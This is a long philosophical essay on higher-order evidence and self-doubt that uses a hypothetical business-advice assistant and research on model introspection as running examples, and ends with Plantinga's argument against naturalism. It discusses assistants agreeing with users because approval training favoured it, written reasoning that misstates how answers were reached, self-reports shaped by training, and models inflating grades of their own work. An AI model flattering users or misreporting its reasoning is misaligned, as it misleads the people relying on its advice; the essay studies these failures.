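Skipper shows in *Higher-Order Defeat and the Impossibility of Self-Misleading Evidence* that this line of thought has a strong consequence. If beliefs should fit both the evidence and one's beliefs about what one ought to believe, then evidence can never support certain false beliefs about what it supports. Many people find both premises obvious and the conclusion hard to believe. Anton's case looks like a counterexample, because the chef's confession seems to support a false belief about Anton's reading of the medical evidence.

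On the right-reasons view, Anton may tell the chef that he must be immune to the mushrooms, since he is confident in B and the evidence supports B. To most people this sounds dogmatic. Anna could make the same argument just as sincerely and then inject the wrong dose. A defender can rightly reply that she would be misapplying the view because her reasons are bad, but she can't discover that from the view itself.

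Another reply is that the view describes ideal reasoners, and that only imperfect ones need to worry about mushrooms. Christensen doubts this, because a perfect reasoner can receive strong evidence that someone has drugged her. The evidence would be misleading, but perfect reasoners respect even misleading evidence, since they can't tell in advance which evidence misleads.

On the right-reasons view, the developer's page is irrelevant to how confident the assistant should be. If the bakery's figures support the verdict and the assistant reached it by reading them properly, it may keep its 80% confidence. If the figures don't support it, the assistant should never have said yes. But the view gives the assistant no way to tell which case it is in, other than the judgement it already made.

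### Believing it while doubting the evidence for it

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson defend a different view, which critics call level-splitting. They agree that a warning about one's reasoning is evidence, but only about the quality of that reasoning. On their view, Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel, because her gauges support that. She should also doubt that her gauges support it, because of the altitude.

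Level-splitting has the merit of using all the evidence, since each piece affects the question it is about. Its defenders also point to ethics, where a similar split seems harmless. For example, a nurse ought to give a certain drug, but a misprinted textbook gives her strong reason to think she ought not to. These two statements about her seem consistent.

Lasonen-Aarnio has a further argument, which is about rules. Suppose the rule is to believe what your evidence supports unless you have reason to think that you are reasoning badly. An agent could then get reason to think that it applies this very exception badly, so the rule needs another exception, and so on without end. One could stop at some rule that no doubt can overturn. But if such rules exist, she asks, why not stop at the first one and let the evidence about fuel settle what to believe about fuel? One could also imagine a single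 enormous rule that lists the right response to every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it would be too complicated for anyone to grasp, and that it would have to be beyond doubt as well. Christensen replies that such a rule may be possible but would hide what matters. A rule that lists the best action in every situation wouldn't show that keeping promises has no value of its own, and in the same way, respect for logic remains an ideal even when an agent has to compromise it. (A related worry is that a calibrationist may have to doubt calibrationism itself.)

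The drawback of level-splitting is that it makes epistemic akrasia rational. With the numbers above, if the figures favour the bakery plan, the assistant should be 80% confident that the plan is sound. But only 500 of its 700 yeses are based on favourable figures, so it should be only about 71% confident that the figures favour the plan. It therefore estimates a 71% chance that its evidence supports 80% confidence and a 29% chance that it supports only 20%. The average weighted by those chances is 63%, yet the assistant stays at 80%.

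Sliwa and Horowitz think that such a state leads to bad decisions. Anton would have to say that dose B is correct and should be given, even though he is probably wrong to be so sure of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lasonen-Aarnio answers that Anton's belief fits his evidence but shows a bad disposition. People who ignore such warnings will often do so when they are impaired, so we can criticise the habit without criticising the belief. This explains why Anton's behaviour alarms us, but it doesn't help him decide whether to give the injection.

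Sliwa and Horowitz also argue that akrasia lets an agent reason away doubts about its own reliability. Suppose the assistant approves forty plans with favourable figures and stays at 80% on each, so that it expects 32 to be sound. Its assumed reliability when it agrees with owners is 63%, which would make about 25 sound. Before any of the forty businesses has opened, it could conclude that it is more reliable than it had thought and that its training probably did no harm. An agent that calibrates expects about 25 from the start, so it can't reason this way.

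Some akrasia may be harmless, though. In Timothy Williamson's example, retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chloe glances at an unmarked clock face whose minute hand jumps from one position to the next. The hand points to 20 minutes past, but she can't be sure of this, so she should be most confident in 20 and somewhat less confident in 19 and 21. She can also work out that if the hand is at 19 or 21, she is more confident in 20 than she should be, and that she can't be less confident in it than she should be. So by her own estimate, her confidence in 20 is probably too high, but it isn't obvious that she should lower it. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, thinks that the more promising way of handling evidence about one's own reliability allows akrasia fairly often, and that this might not be a bad thing.

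Horowitz has argued that Chloe's case is special because what is rational for her to believe differs from what is true in a way she can predict. In ordinary cases the two go together. If the bakery's figures don't support the plan, that is a reason to think the plan is unsound, so the assistant can't doubt that the figures support the plan and stay just as confident that the plan is sound.

### What the assistant should tell the owner

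The table shows how confident the assistant should be that the plan is sound once it has said yes and then read the developer's page. The table uses the same invented numbers as before.

| View | If the figures favour the plan | If the figures count against the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate to the verdict | 63% | 63% |
| Calibrate to the evidence (Sliwa and Horowitz) | 63% | 20%, because a no to an owner deserves 80% |
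| Right reasons | 80%, and the figures support this | 20%, and the yes was a mistake from the start |
| Level-splitting | 80%, while only 71% sure that the figures favour the plan | 20%, while 71% sure that the figures favour the plan |

The assistant can work out only the first row's number from the information it has. To use any other row, it has to know which column it belongs in, and an assistant that echoed the owner will usually think that the figures favour the plan. The harm occurs in the right-hand column, where the owner is about to put her savings into a bakery with a one-in-five chance of succeeding.

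This is a good reason for the assistant to calibrate to its verdict when it decides what to say. The other views may still be correct about what the figures support, which matters to anyone who can check the figures independently. The owner faces a one in five chance that the plan is unsound at 80% confidence and more than one in three at 63%, so a loan that made sense before the assistant read the page may no longer make sense afterwards.

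## Can the agent find the distortion by examining itself?

In the invented example, the bakery assistant could be only 63% confident in a yes because it couldn't tell which of its yeses came from the owner's hopes. If it could tell from its reasoning whether her hopes had produced a particular yes, it could stay 80% confident when they hadn't and start again when they had. People try something similar when they ask themselves whether they are being fair, and psychologists have studied how well it works.

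### Why people find no trace of bias

People tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Doctors, for example, expect gifts from drug companies to influence other doctors but not themselves. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) reviews many such findings. In one study, college students read descriptions of several biases and rated themselves less prone to each than the average American. Travellers at an airport did the same when they compared themselves with the other people there that day.

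Vanity probably explains some of it, but Pronin also blames the way people check for bias. They judge other people by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward for biased thoughts and motives. Bias usually works without the person's awareness, so a doctor who honestly searches her mind for a wish to repay a drug company's lunch will find none. Her prescriptions before and after the lunch would be much better evidence.

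Warning people about a bias has had only limited success. In one experiment, people took a supposed test of social intelligence, and those told they had done well thought the test more valid than those told they had done badly. After the researchers explained this bias, participants were more willing to admit that it might have affected another participant than that it had affected them. Teaching people that introspection is a poor guide to bias did remove this blind spot, but Pronin leaves open whether people who learn this go on to correct their judgements.

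Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) dispute her explanation in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. They also found a blind spot. In their first experiment, 653 adults rated their own susceptibility to bias at 4.20 on average on a seven-point scale, and the average respondent's at 4.73. But the researchers' descriptions of the biases had told participants that people in general show them. Participants may have repeated this when rating others, since the descriptions told them nothing definite about themselves. This explanation gained the most support of the three the researchers tested.

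If they are right, the blind spot may not be much of a failure of self-knowledge. But a doctor could rate herself as biased as her colleagues and still not know whether the lunch changed today's prescription. The bakery assistant has the same difficulty. It knows that its training favoured agreement, but it needs to know whether that affected this verdict.

### Can a model detect a change to its own processing?

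An experimenter can do something close to placing a thought in a language model and then asking the model about it, which isn't possible with a person. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity of Claude models just before they answered the request "Tell me about" followed by a word. He subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern that represents that word. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

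A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept. If the word came first, the model could have worked out the concept by reading its own answer. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. In one typical failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

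Suppose the bakery assistant could detect its own echoes equally well, finding one in five with no false alarms. In the earlier example, 400 of its 700 yeses were echoes, half of them about sound plans. A search would expose 80 echoes and leave 620 yeses, 400 of them about sound plans. So if the assistant searched and found no echo behind a yes, it could raise its confidence that the plan was sound from 63% to about 65%.

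Even that is probably an overestimate, because Lindsey's models knew what to look for. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

Other researchers have since reproduced the basic result in models that anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did so in Qwen-32B. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts in two much larger models. Among coherent answers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection up to 54% of the time, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B up to 32%. Neither reported one in the few dozen trials without an injection. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time and Llama at most 13%, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude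 that the models can detect that something is odd without being able to identify it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models specifically detect changes to their processing. They added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone and only wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two of the models that had reproduced Lindsey's result, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Both models still failed to distinguish these trials from real injections when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as an answer. A general sensitivity to anything irregular would explain these results. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the experiments haven't shown that models can introspect.

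A sensitivity to irregularity would be of little use to the bakery assistant. After approval training, the model normally agrees with a hopeful owner, so there may be nothing irregular to detect.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity earlier, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently judged what it had meant partly by its earlier internal states, which is a real form of self-knowledge. But someone who alters those states can also alter what the model accepts as its own. Training alters the network that produces all of these states, so if flattery led the assistant to say yes, it might find nothing in itself that conflicts with that answer.

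Training also affects what a model says about its internal states. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested successive versions of the model OLMo-3.1-32B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. It gained a modest ability to do so only after preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. So the kind of training that can make a model flatter people may also make its reports about itself more accurate.

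Other parts of training seem to suppress those reports. When Macar and colleagues removed a component of Gemma3-27B's internal activity associated with refusing requests, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. They suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a model's statement that it finds nothing wrong with itself may reflect which answers training favoured more than what is going on inside it.

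### Does a model know its own tendencies?

Approval training leaves a lasting tendency, which models may be better at reporting than a single event such as an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald describe work in which Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky decisions. The models could then describe these tendencies when asked. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and others (2025), who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when classifying cases. The models reported the weights accurately. The bakery assistant needs to do something similar, since it may give too much weight to the owner's hopes.

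Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. According to Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour, but only on simple tasks.

But a true self-description doesn't have to come from self-examination. Lindsey points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, a type of neural network, because training taught it to say so. Reading many articles about sycophantic chatbots could likewise lead an assistant to say that it tends to agree with users. Plunkett and colleagues allow that their models may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their own processing. Stored knowledge can still be useful, but here it would add nothing to what is on the developer's page.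 The assistant could know its general tendency perfectly and still not know whether it said yes in this case only because the user held that view.

### Information that a model has but does not report

A model's internal activity may contain evidence of its mistakes that the model can't put into words. Researchers look for this evidence with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the internal activity. Agolli cites Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained probes to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. They scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For one model on one set of questions, the probe scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74.

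The gap is substantial, but 0.74 is well above guessing, so asking the model was still useful. The probes also transferred poorly between sets of questions, so a probe that worked on trivia might fail on business plans.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found a much wider gap. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. On the same kind of scale, their answers scored about 0.5007, no better than guessing. Yet probes at the site of the change, which he tried in two of the models, detected it with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model he had trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly, so the test could have detected the ability in the others if they had it. The models had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, and most of the successes described above came from larger ones. Size may explain the difference, though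 Ferrara also used stricter controls.

One of his models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was noticeably less confident in it when he had made a change. Its confidence scored 0.647. An agent might therefore learn more about itself from its confidence in an answer than from the answer itself.

Confidence also seems to affect whether a model keeps an answer. Agolli reports that Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. When it received contrary advice, the model readily changed its answer if its confidence was below a certain level, but abruptly became resistant above that level. The same group later found that internal confidence also influences whether models decline to answer.

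The confidence that models express in words can be less useful. Jiawei Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it didn't guide whether models declined to answer, even when the penalties for mistakes made declining the best choice. So when an assistant puts its confidence at 60%, that figure may differ from the confidence that affects what it does.

### Does written reasoning show where an answer came from?

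Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The bakery assistant could reread its chain of thought and look for the step where the owner's hopes influenced it. This works only if the text reflects the process that produced the verdict, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* collects reasons to doubt that it does.

In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A 2024 paper from New York University showed that strings of dots could sometimes substitute for readable steps. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley examined leading open reasoning models on mathematics questions and found that 30 to 60% of the steps had very little effect on the answer.

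The last result also means that a large share of the written reasoning steps did have an effect. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that one well-known set of critical results, from Apple, came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 don't have. He may be right, but those results concern whether models can solve problems, not whether the text shows how they solved them. Pavel Izmailov, who works on reasoning models at Anthropic and New York University, doubts that the usual training encourages models to show how they solved a problem. It rewards a model for reaching the right answer, which the model can do while giving a misleading account.

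The owner can check the assistant's sums even if the sums don't show how it reached its verdict. But her hopes may have influenced the analysis even if it never mentions them, just as the lunch may have influenced the doctor even though the doctor's conscience is clear.

### Should the agent drop a conclusion it judges unjustified?

The assistant may look for the distortion, find nothing definite, and still judge that it isn't justified in saying yes. Agolli asks whether an agent in that situation should always withdraw its conclusion, and calls a rule requiring this "the veto".

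In his main example, an agent reads a program's source code and correctly infers that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, though it can't point to an error. The warning is mistaken this time, but the agent can't know that, and its self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning. If the agent keeps its conclusion anyway, it is epistemically akratic.

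Agolli thinks the best case for the veto comes from Lasonen-Aarnio. An agent would do best to drop its conclusion when a warning is accurate and keep it when the warning is misleading. But to do this it would have to be sensitive to errors it had failed to notice, and Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that humans can be. If an agent has to treat all warnings alike, and most are accurate, it should drop its conclusion whenever it is warned.

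Agolli replies that an internal signal might affect which conclusions an artificial agent keeps, even if the agent can't detect that signal when it assesses itself. Similarly, a probe can find errors that are missing from a model's own reports. He imagines a thousand conclusions that have each received a warning, 900 of them reached by defective reasoning and 100 by sound reasoning. The agent gains a point for keeping a soundly reasoned conclusion, loses a point for keeping a defectively reasoned one, and scores nothing for dropping either kind.

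An agent that drops everything scores 0, and one that keeps everything scores −800, so without further information the veto is right. Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and only 45 of the 900 defective ones. If it keeps only the conclusions that come with the signal, it scores 50. Its self-assessment can't use the signal but is based on separate evidence, such as an imperfect check of the reasoning, and approves a conclusion when the check is favourable.

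| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 | Keeps the conclusion |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 | Keeps the conclusion |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 | Drops the conclusion |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 | Drops the conclusion |

The self-assessment approves 40 sound cases and rejects 880 defective ones, so it is right in 920 of 1,000 cases. But the veto would change what the agent does only in the 101 cases in the second row, where the agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those cases, so imposing the veto would lower the score from 50 to 37.

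The impressive overall record comes mostly from the bottom row. The agent was going to drop those 836 defective conclusions anyway, so they are not evidence about whether the self-assessment should overrule the agent. This part of Agolli's argument isn't specific to language models. Someone who hires an adviser with a 92% record should also ask how often the adviser is right when the two of them disagree.

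When an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Agolli describes an auditing agent that sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the agent correctly assesses its conclusion as unsupported but keeps it anyway. From the outside, this looks the same as the source code case, but here the agent should drop its conclusion. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could learn to approve of whatever it already believes.

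### Checking instead of withdrawing

Agolli proposes that a negative self-assessment should lead the agent to scrutinise a conclusion without forcing it to withdraw that conclusion. The agent might verify the conclusion, report it with a qualification, or delay any irreversible action. A negative self-assessment should force withdrawal only if evidence shows that this would help the agent distinguish sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Agolli also wants designers to let the self-assessment use the internal signal, provided that it also includes separate checks and can still contradict the signal.

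His example shows why checking is worthwhile. Suppose that reporting a conclusion is scored the same way as keeping one, and that each check deducts 0.2 points and always reveals whether the reasoning was sound. If the agent reports all 101 disputed conclusions without checking, it scores 57 − 44 = 13 points. If it checks them all and reports only the sound ones, it scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 conclusions that pass the self-assessment, checking would lower the score from 37 to 30.2. The agent can therefore use the self-assessment to decide which conclusions to check, even though it is a poor guide to which ones to drop.

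The bakery assistant could follow this advice without any internal signal. Of its 700 yeses, 440 are right and 260 are wrong, so keeping them all scores 180 points under Agolli's scoring and withdrawing them all scores zero. The developer's page is a much weaker warning than one that is right nine times in ten. But a wrong yes may cost the owner her savings. If a wrong yes costs her more than about 1.7 times what a right yes gains her, keeping them all does worse than withdrawing them all. The assistant should therefore tell her that it leans towards yes, that its training may have biased it that way, and that she should count the customers at similar shops before she signs a lease.

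Agolli acknowledges that the studies he cites concern whether a model's answer is correct, while his argument needs a signal that tracks whether its reasoning was sound. A model could reach a flattering verdict through unsound reasoning and happen to be right, and a signal of correctness would then support keeping that verdict. He also acknowledges that no study has yet measured a signal of soundness, or shown that such a signal still guides a model after a credible warning while the model's self-assessment can't use it.

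With Agolli's numbers, the signal would also have to be more than nine times as likely to be present when the reasoning is sound as when it is defective. In his example it is nineteen times as likely. An agent that relied on a signal present in 80% of sound cases and 20% of defective ones would keep 80 sound conclusions and 180 defective ones, for a score of −100. Until someone finds a good enough signal, an agent that receives warnings as reliable as these should probably stop relying on the conclusions they concern, at least until it has checked them.

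### Could approval training corrupt the signal?

The most obvious candidate for the signal is the model's internal confidence, but in Yao and colleagues' experiments later training raised confidence far more than accuracy. Suppose training left Agolli's signal present in 95% of sound cases but made it present in 15% of defective cases, up from 5%. The agent would then keep 95 sound conclusions and 135 defective ones and score −40, so the veto would again be the better rule. The signal loses its advantage over the veto once it is present in about 10.6% of defective cases.

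The signal might also stop controlling which answers the agent keeps. Kumaran and colleagues found that a confident model resists contrary advice, but Yao and colleagues' finished models sometimes gave up firmly held correct answers when a user merely objected. If an objection can do that, a user's approval may also lead a model to keep a badly supported answer. The bakery assistant might then stand by its yes after reading the developer's page only because the owner still wants that answer, which would make it like the agent with the invoice.

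Agolli's example works because the signal and the self-assessment draw on different evidence, so each can catch errors that the other misses. Approval training could give both the same fault. An assistant that had learned to treat a hopeful owner's plan as strong could be confident in its verdict and approve of its own reasoning. Because the two would agree, nothing would trigger a check. Agolli cites related work by David Africa and Hans Ting (2025), who found that when a model's rewards depend on how it grades its own work, the grades rise without a matching gain in accuracy.

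This doesn't show that approval training corrupts the signal, which may well have survived on questions that raters could easily check. Agolli suggests testing candidate signals on investigations where researchers know whether the reasoning was sound, including true conclusions from bad reasoning and false ones from good reasoning. For a model with approval training, researchers should also vary whether the user hopes for the conclusion. A signal might be present in only 5% of all cases of defective reasoning but in 30% of those where the conclusion pleases the user. It would then fail more often in the cases where the bakery assistant most needs it.

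## Does doubting all of one's faculties undermine the doubt itself?

If approval training can distort an assistant's verdicts, its confidence and its assessment of its own reasoning, the assistant might conclude that it shouldn't trust its thinking at all. But it would have to trust its thinking to reach that conclusion. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga finds the same difficulty for humans and uses it to argue against naturalism, the belief that there is no God or anything like God.

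### An argument against unguided evolution

Plantinga accepts that humans evolved. His target is the combination of evolution with naturalism, which implies that nobody guided the process. He calls a faculty such as memory or reason reliable if the great bulk of the beliefs it produces are true, and he argues roughly as follows:

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human faculties are reliable is either low or inscrutable, meaning that we can't tell what it is.
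2. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a defeater for the belief that their own faculties are reliable.
3. They therefore have a defeater for every belief that those faculties produce, which means all their beliefs.
4. Naturalism and evolution are among those beliefs, so nobody who sees all this can rationally accept the two together.

Plantinga supports the second step with analogies. In one, which he discusses at length in *It's No Illusion!*, a drug called XX ruins the memory, perception and reasoning of 95% of the people who take it. The other 5% have a gene that makes it harmless. He thinks that someone who comes to believe they have taken XX has a defeater for trusting their faculties, even if everything still seems normal to them.

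The philosopher William Talbott objects that such a person could notice that their memories and experiences still fit together. Plantinga answers that if we learned that someone else, Sam, had taken XX and that his experiences seemed coherent to him, we would still put the chance that he is reliable at about 5%.

That is right if people whom the drug has damaged also feel coherent, as Plantinga assumes in one version of the case. If only one in twenty damaged people felt coherent, then out of 1,000 people who took XX, 50 immune people and about 48 damaged ones would feel coherent, and Sam's chance of being immune would be about 51%. So feeling coherent is useful evidence only against faults that would usually disrupt that feeling.

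### How likely are reliable faculties?

Plantinga estimates the probability in the first step by asking whether a belief's content, meaning what it represents as true, affects behaviour. Naturalists usually say that a belief is a structure in the brain. Such a structure can move muscles by sending electrical impulses, but it is hard to see how its being about tigers rather than teapots affects what it does. If content doesn't affect behaviour, natural selection can't favour creatures for having true beliefs.

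He puts the probability that content makes no difference at 0.7, and the probability of reliable faculties in that case at 0.2. If content does affect behaviour, he allows a probability of 0.9. (He also considers creatures whose beliefs affect behaviour but harm them, and sets this possibility aside as very unlikely.) With *R* for reliable faculties, *N* for naturalism and *E* for evolution, this gives

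$$P(R \mid N \& E) = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

Plantinga calls these figures the merest approximations and says that changing them makes little difference. But one of his own alternatives, in which a belief's content is as likely as not to affect behaviour, raises the probability that our faculties are reliable above one half, to 0.55.

The first step of the argument depends less on biology than on how the mind works. Many people first respond that selection favours accurate beliefs, but raising Plantinga's 0.9 to 1 lifts the result only from 0.41 to 0.44. Being 95% sure that the content of beliefs affects behaviour, with his other numbers unchanged, lifts it to about 0.87.

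Plantinga (2000), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, also thinks accuracy is less useful than it looks. He imagines a tribe whose members think that everything is a witch. They believe that this witch is good to eat and that one is dangerous, and they behave sensibly, although nearly all their beliefs are false if there are no witches. One could object that they are right about which things are good to eat, and that this is what matters. He answers that we can invent stranger schemes of belief that lack even this loose accuracy and still produce the same behaviour.

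Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, point out that selection acts on the variants that actually occur, not on all those we can imagine. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting at them because no zebra ever had a machine gun, not because running works better. Likewise, the stranger a scheme of false beliefs is, the less reason there is to think any of our ancestors had it. Plantinga does have one example that clearly occurred, since naturalists themselves think religious belief is false, widespread and useful. But this example gives us much more reason to doubt our beliefs about religion and metaphysics than our beliefs about food and predators.

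A passage from Omar Mirza's dissertation, reproduced in exapologist's *Quote of Day* (2018), describes a related intuition. If every mostly mistaken way of forming beliefs were a point on a plane, a dart thrown at the plane would almost certainly miss the few points where the mistakes happen to cancel out and the creature does about as well as one with reliable faculties. In *Naturalism and Darwin's Doubt* (2003), Mirza argues that the main objections to Plantinga published up to then all fail.

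### Treating beliefs as coin tosses

An objector might say that if a belief helped a creature's ancestors survive, the best explanation is usually that it was true. Plantinga replies that the belief helped because the brain structure underlying it caused useful behaviour, and that structure would have caused the same behaviour whether the belief's content was true or false. He concludes that we should give each belief a 0.5 probability of being true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that at least three quarters are true is then less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

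That tiny number depends on the assumption that the beliefs are independent, but beliefs that come from the same senses tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose half of all creatures have senses that are right 95% of the time, and the other half have senses that are right 5% of the time. A belief picked at random is still 50% likely to be true, but the probability that a given creature has reliable senses is also 50%.

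Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction*, objects to the probability of 0.5. Suppose a new watchman says that a passer-by is a wanted criminal. If we put the chance that he is right at 0.5 because he has no record, do the same for each later report, and multiply, we can prove that he is a bad watchman before he has done any work. His reliability depends on how often he raises the alarm when a criminal passes and how often he raises it when an innocent person does. Similarly, if a creature's having a belief doesn't change the probability that the belief is true, the creature must be as likely to have the belief when it is false as when it is true. Assuming this means assuming that the creature is unreliable, which is what Plantinga set out to show.

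Marques Segundo also thinks that Plantinga leaves out variation, which selection requires. A football club choosing between goalkeepers who stop 90%, 50% and fewer than 50% of shots would still consider those figures, even though a team with a bad goalkeeper can win.

Plantinga's reason for ignoring truth is that only brain structure affects behaviour. Fitelson and Sober's paper contains the better answer. Someone who already knows that a storm is coming learns nothing more about rain from a barometer, but the barometer still predicts rain. Similarly, once we know that a belief produces useful behaviour, learning that it is true may not help us predict whether it will spread. But true beliefs could still produce useful behaviour more often than false ones.

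For that to happen, a brain structure's content must be connected to what the structure does. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain such a connection, but Plantinga thinks the attempt fails, partly because it implies that nobody can have two different beliefs that are logically equivalent. That would be a serious fault in a theory of mathematical belief, since all mathematical truths are necessary and therefore equivalent in a broad sense. It matters less for beliefs about tigers, so this objection gives little support to a figure as high as 0.7.

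### Is a low probability a reason for doubt?

Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, argues that even if the probability is low, Plantinga hasn't shown that a defeater follows. When a poker player looks at her five cards, the probability of that exact hand given a fair deal is about 1 in 2.6 million, but she should still believe she holds it. Inscrutable probabilities usually don't create defeaters either. As Fitelson and Sober remark, few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, and this is no reason to doubt special relativity.

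Plantinga agrees that a low probability isn't enough in general, but he thinks the origin of a faculty is special because it bears directly on whether the faculty is reliable. Merricks answers with the example of a telephone that has worked without trouble for years. Its owner learns that nearly all phones from the same manufacturer are unreliable. The obvious conclusion is that she was lucky, not that she should stop trusting her phone.

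Merricks says he can't think of a case in which someone starts out justified in a belief and a low probability alone defeats that justification. The drug XX seems to provide one. Before taking it, the person was justified in trusting their faculties, but few of us would let them drive home afterwards on the assumption that those faculties were probably unaffected. However, XX differs from evolution in its timing. The drug acts after the person has built up a good record, so that record is only weak evidence that their faculties still work. Evolution shaped human faculties before anyone used them to build a bridge or predict an eclipse, so these successes are evidence about whether it made them reliable.

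Plantinga replies that we know about the bridges and eclipses only through the faculties in question. The owner of the phone, by contrast, could check it with her own ears and her friends' reports. This weakens Merricks's analogy, but it doesn't restore the XX analogy, because a record that one can't check independently is still different from one that a drug has made out of date.

The case for doubt is weaker still if the probability is merely inscrutable. Plantinga compares this situation to having a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates technology and deliberately makes some of his instruments unreliable, but the owner's sabotage is a positive reason for suspicion. In another of his examples, an astronaut finds a device on a distant planet that emits English sentences about things like what Caesar ate for breakfast. She should stop believing it when she realises that she has no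 idea what it is for, but she never had any good reason to believe it. Merricks's complaint was about people who start with a good reason for their belief.

Ignorance alone gives Plantinga a defeater only if we accept something like the demanding principle that Vavova rejected, which requires us to have independent reason to think we are *not* mistaken. Under her modest principle, not knowing how reliable evolution made us is no reason to revise our beliefs.

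### How far does the distrust spread?

Fitelson and Sober also question whether someone who distrusts their faculties must distrust every belief. Someone can give up the claim that at least 90% of their beliefs are true and still think that at least half are. Plantinga goes too far in saying that a person who has stopped believing their faculties are reliable should regard each belief as no more likely to be true than false. If 70% of a person's beliefs were true, their faculties wouldn't be reliable in his sense, but any one of their beliefs would still be more likely to be true than false.

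A single figure for reliability also hides important differences between subjects. Fitelson and Sober would give each subject its own degree of reliability. We would then expect evolution to have made people good at practical matters that affect survival, and worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. This expectation is close to the limited doubt Wollen found in Darwin.

However, limiting the doubt doesn't always save the belief that caused it. Evolving Thoughts' *Plantinga's EAAN Revisited* contains a version of the evolutionary argument against naturalism (EAAN) that covers only metaphysical beliefs. If evolution gives us a reason to distrust those beliefs, we have a reason to distrust naturalism, which is one of them, but not the belief that there is a tree outside. We would also have a reason to distrust much of the argument itself, because it relies on abstract claims about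 minds and probability. Whether a doubt undermines itself therefore depends less on how many beliefs it covers than on whether it covers the ones it is based on.

### Does trust return?

Doubting all of one's faculties also casts doubt on the reasoning that led to the doubt. A naturalist who trusts her reasoning follows Plantinga's argument and concludes that she shouldn't trust her reasoning. She then has no reason to accept the argument, so she seems free to trust her reasoning again. But when she does, the argument looks as good as before.

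Plantinga connects this with David Hume, who wrote that his reasoning had left him in "the deepest darkness" until he dined and played backgammon with his friends. Plantinga says that a defeater for every belief is also a defeater for the belief that one has a defeater. He pictures a sceptic who doubts her beliefs, then her doubts, then the beliefs that led to those doubts.

The naturalist could stop doubting her reasoning once the doubt has defeated itself, since she doubted it only because of an argument she no longer has grounds to accept. Fitelson and Sober find support for this in one of Plantinga's own principles, that one belief can't defeat another if a person rationally thinks the first is justified by the second. Naturalists may well think they are justified in believing in evolution only because their faculties are reliable. If so, their belief in evolution can't defeat their trust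 in those faculties.

But the principle would protect too much. Someone who learns from the label on an empty bottle that they have just swallowed XX is relying on their eyes and memory, so under the principle the label could never count against those faculties. Plantinga says in a footnote that the naturalist doesn't regain trust, because whatever defeats the doubt in this way is itself a further defeater for trust.

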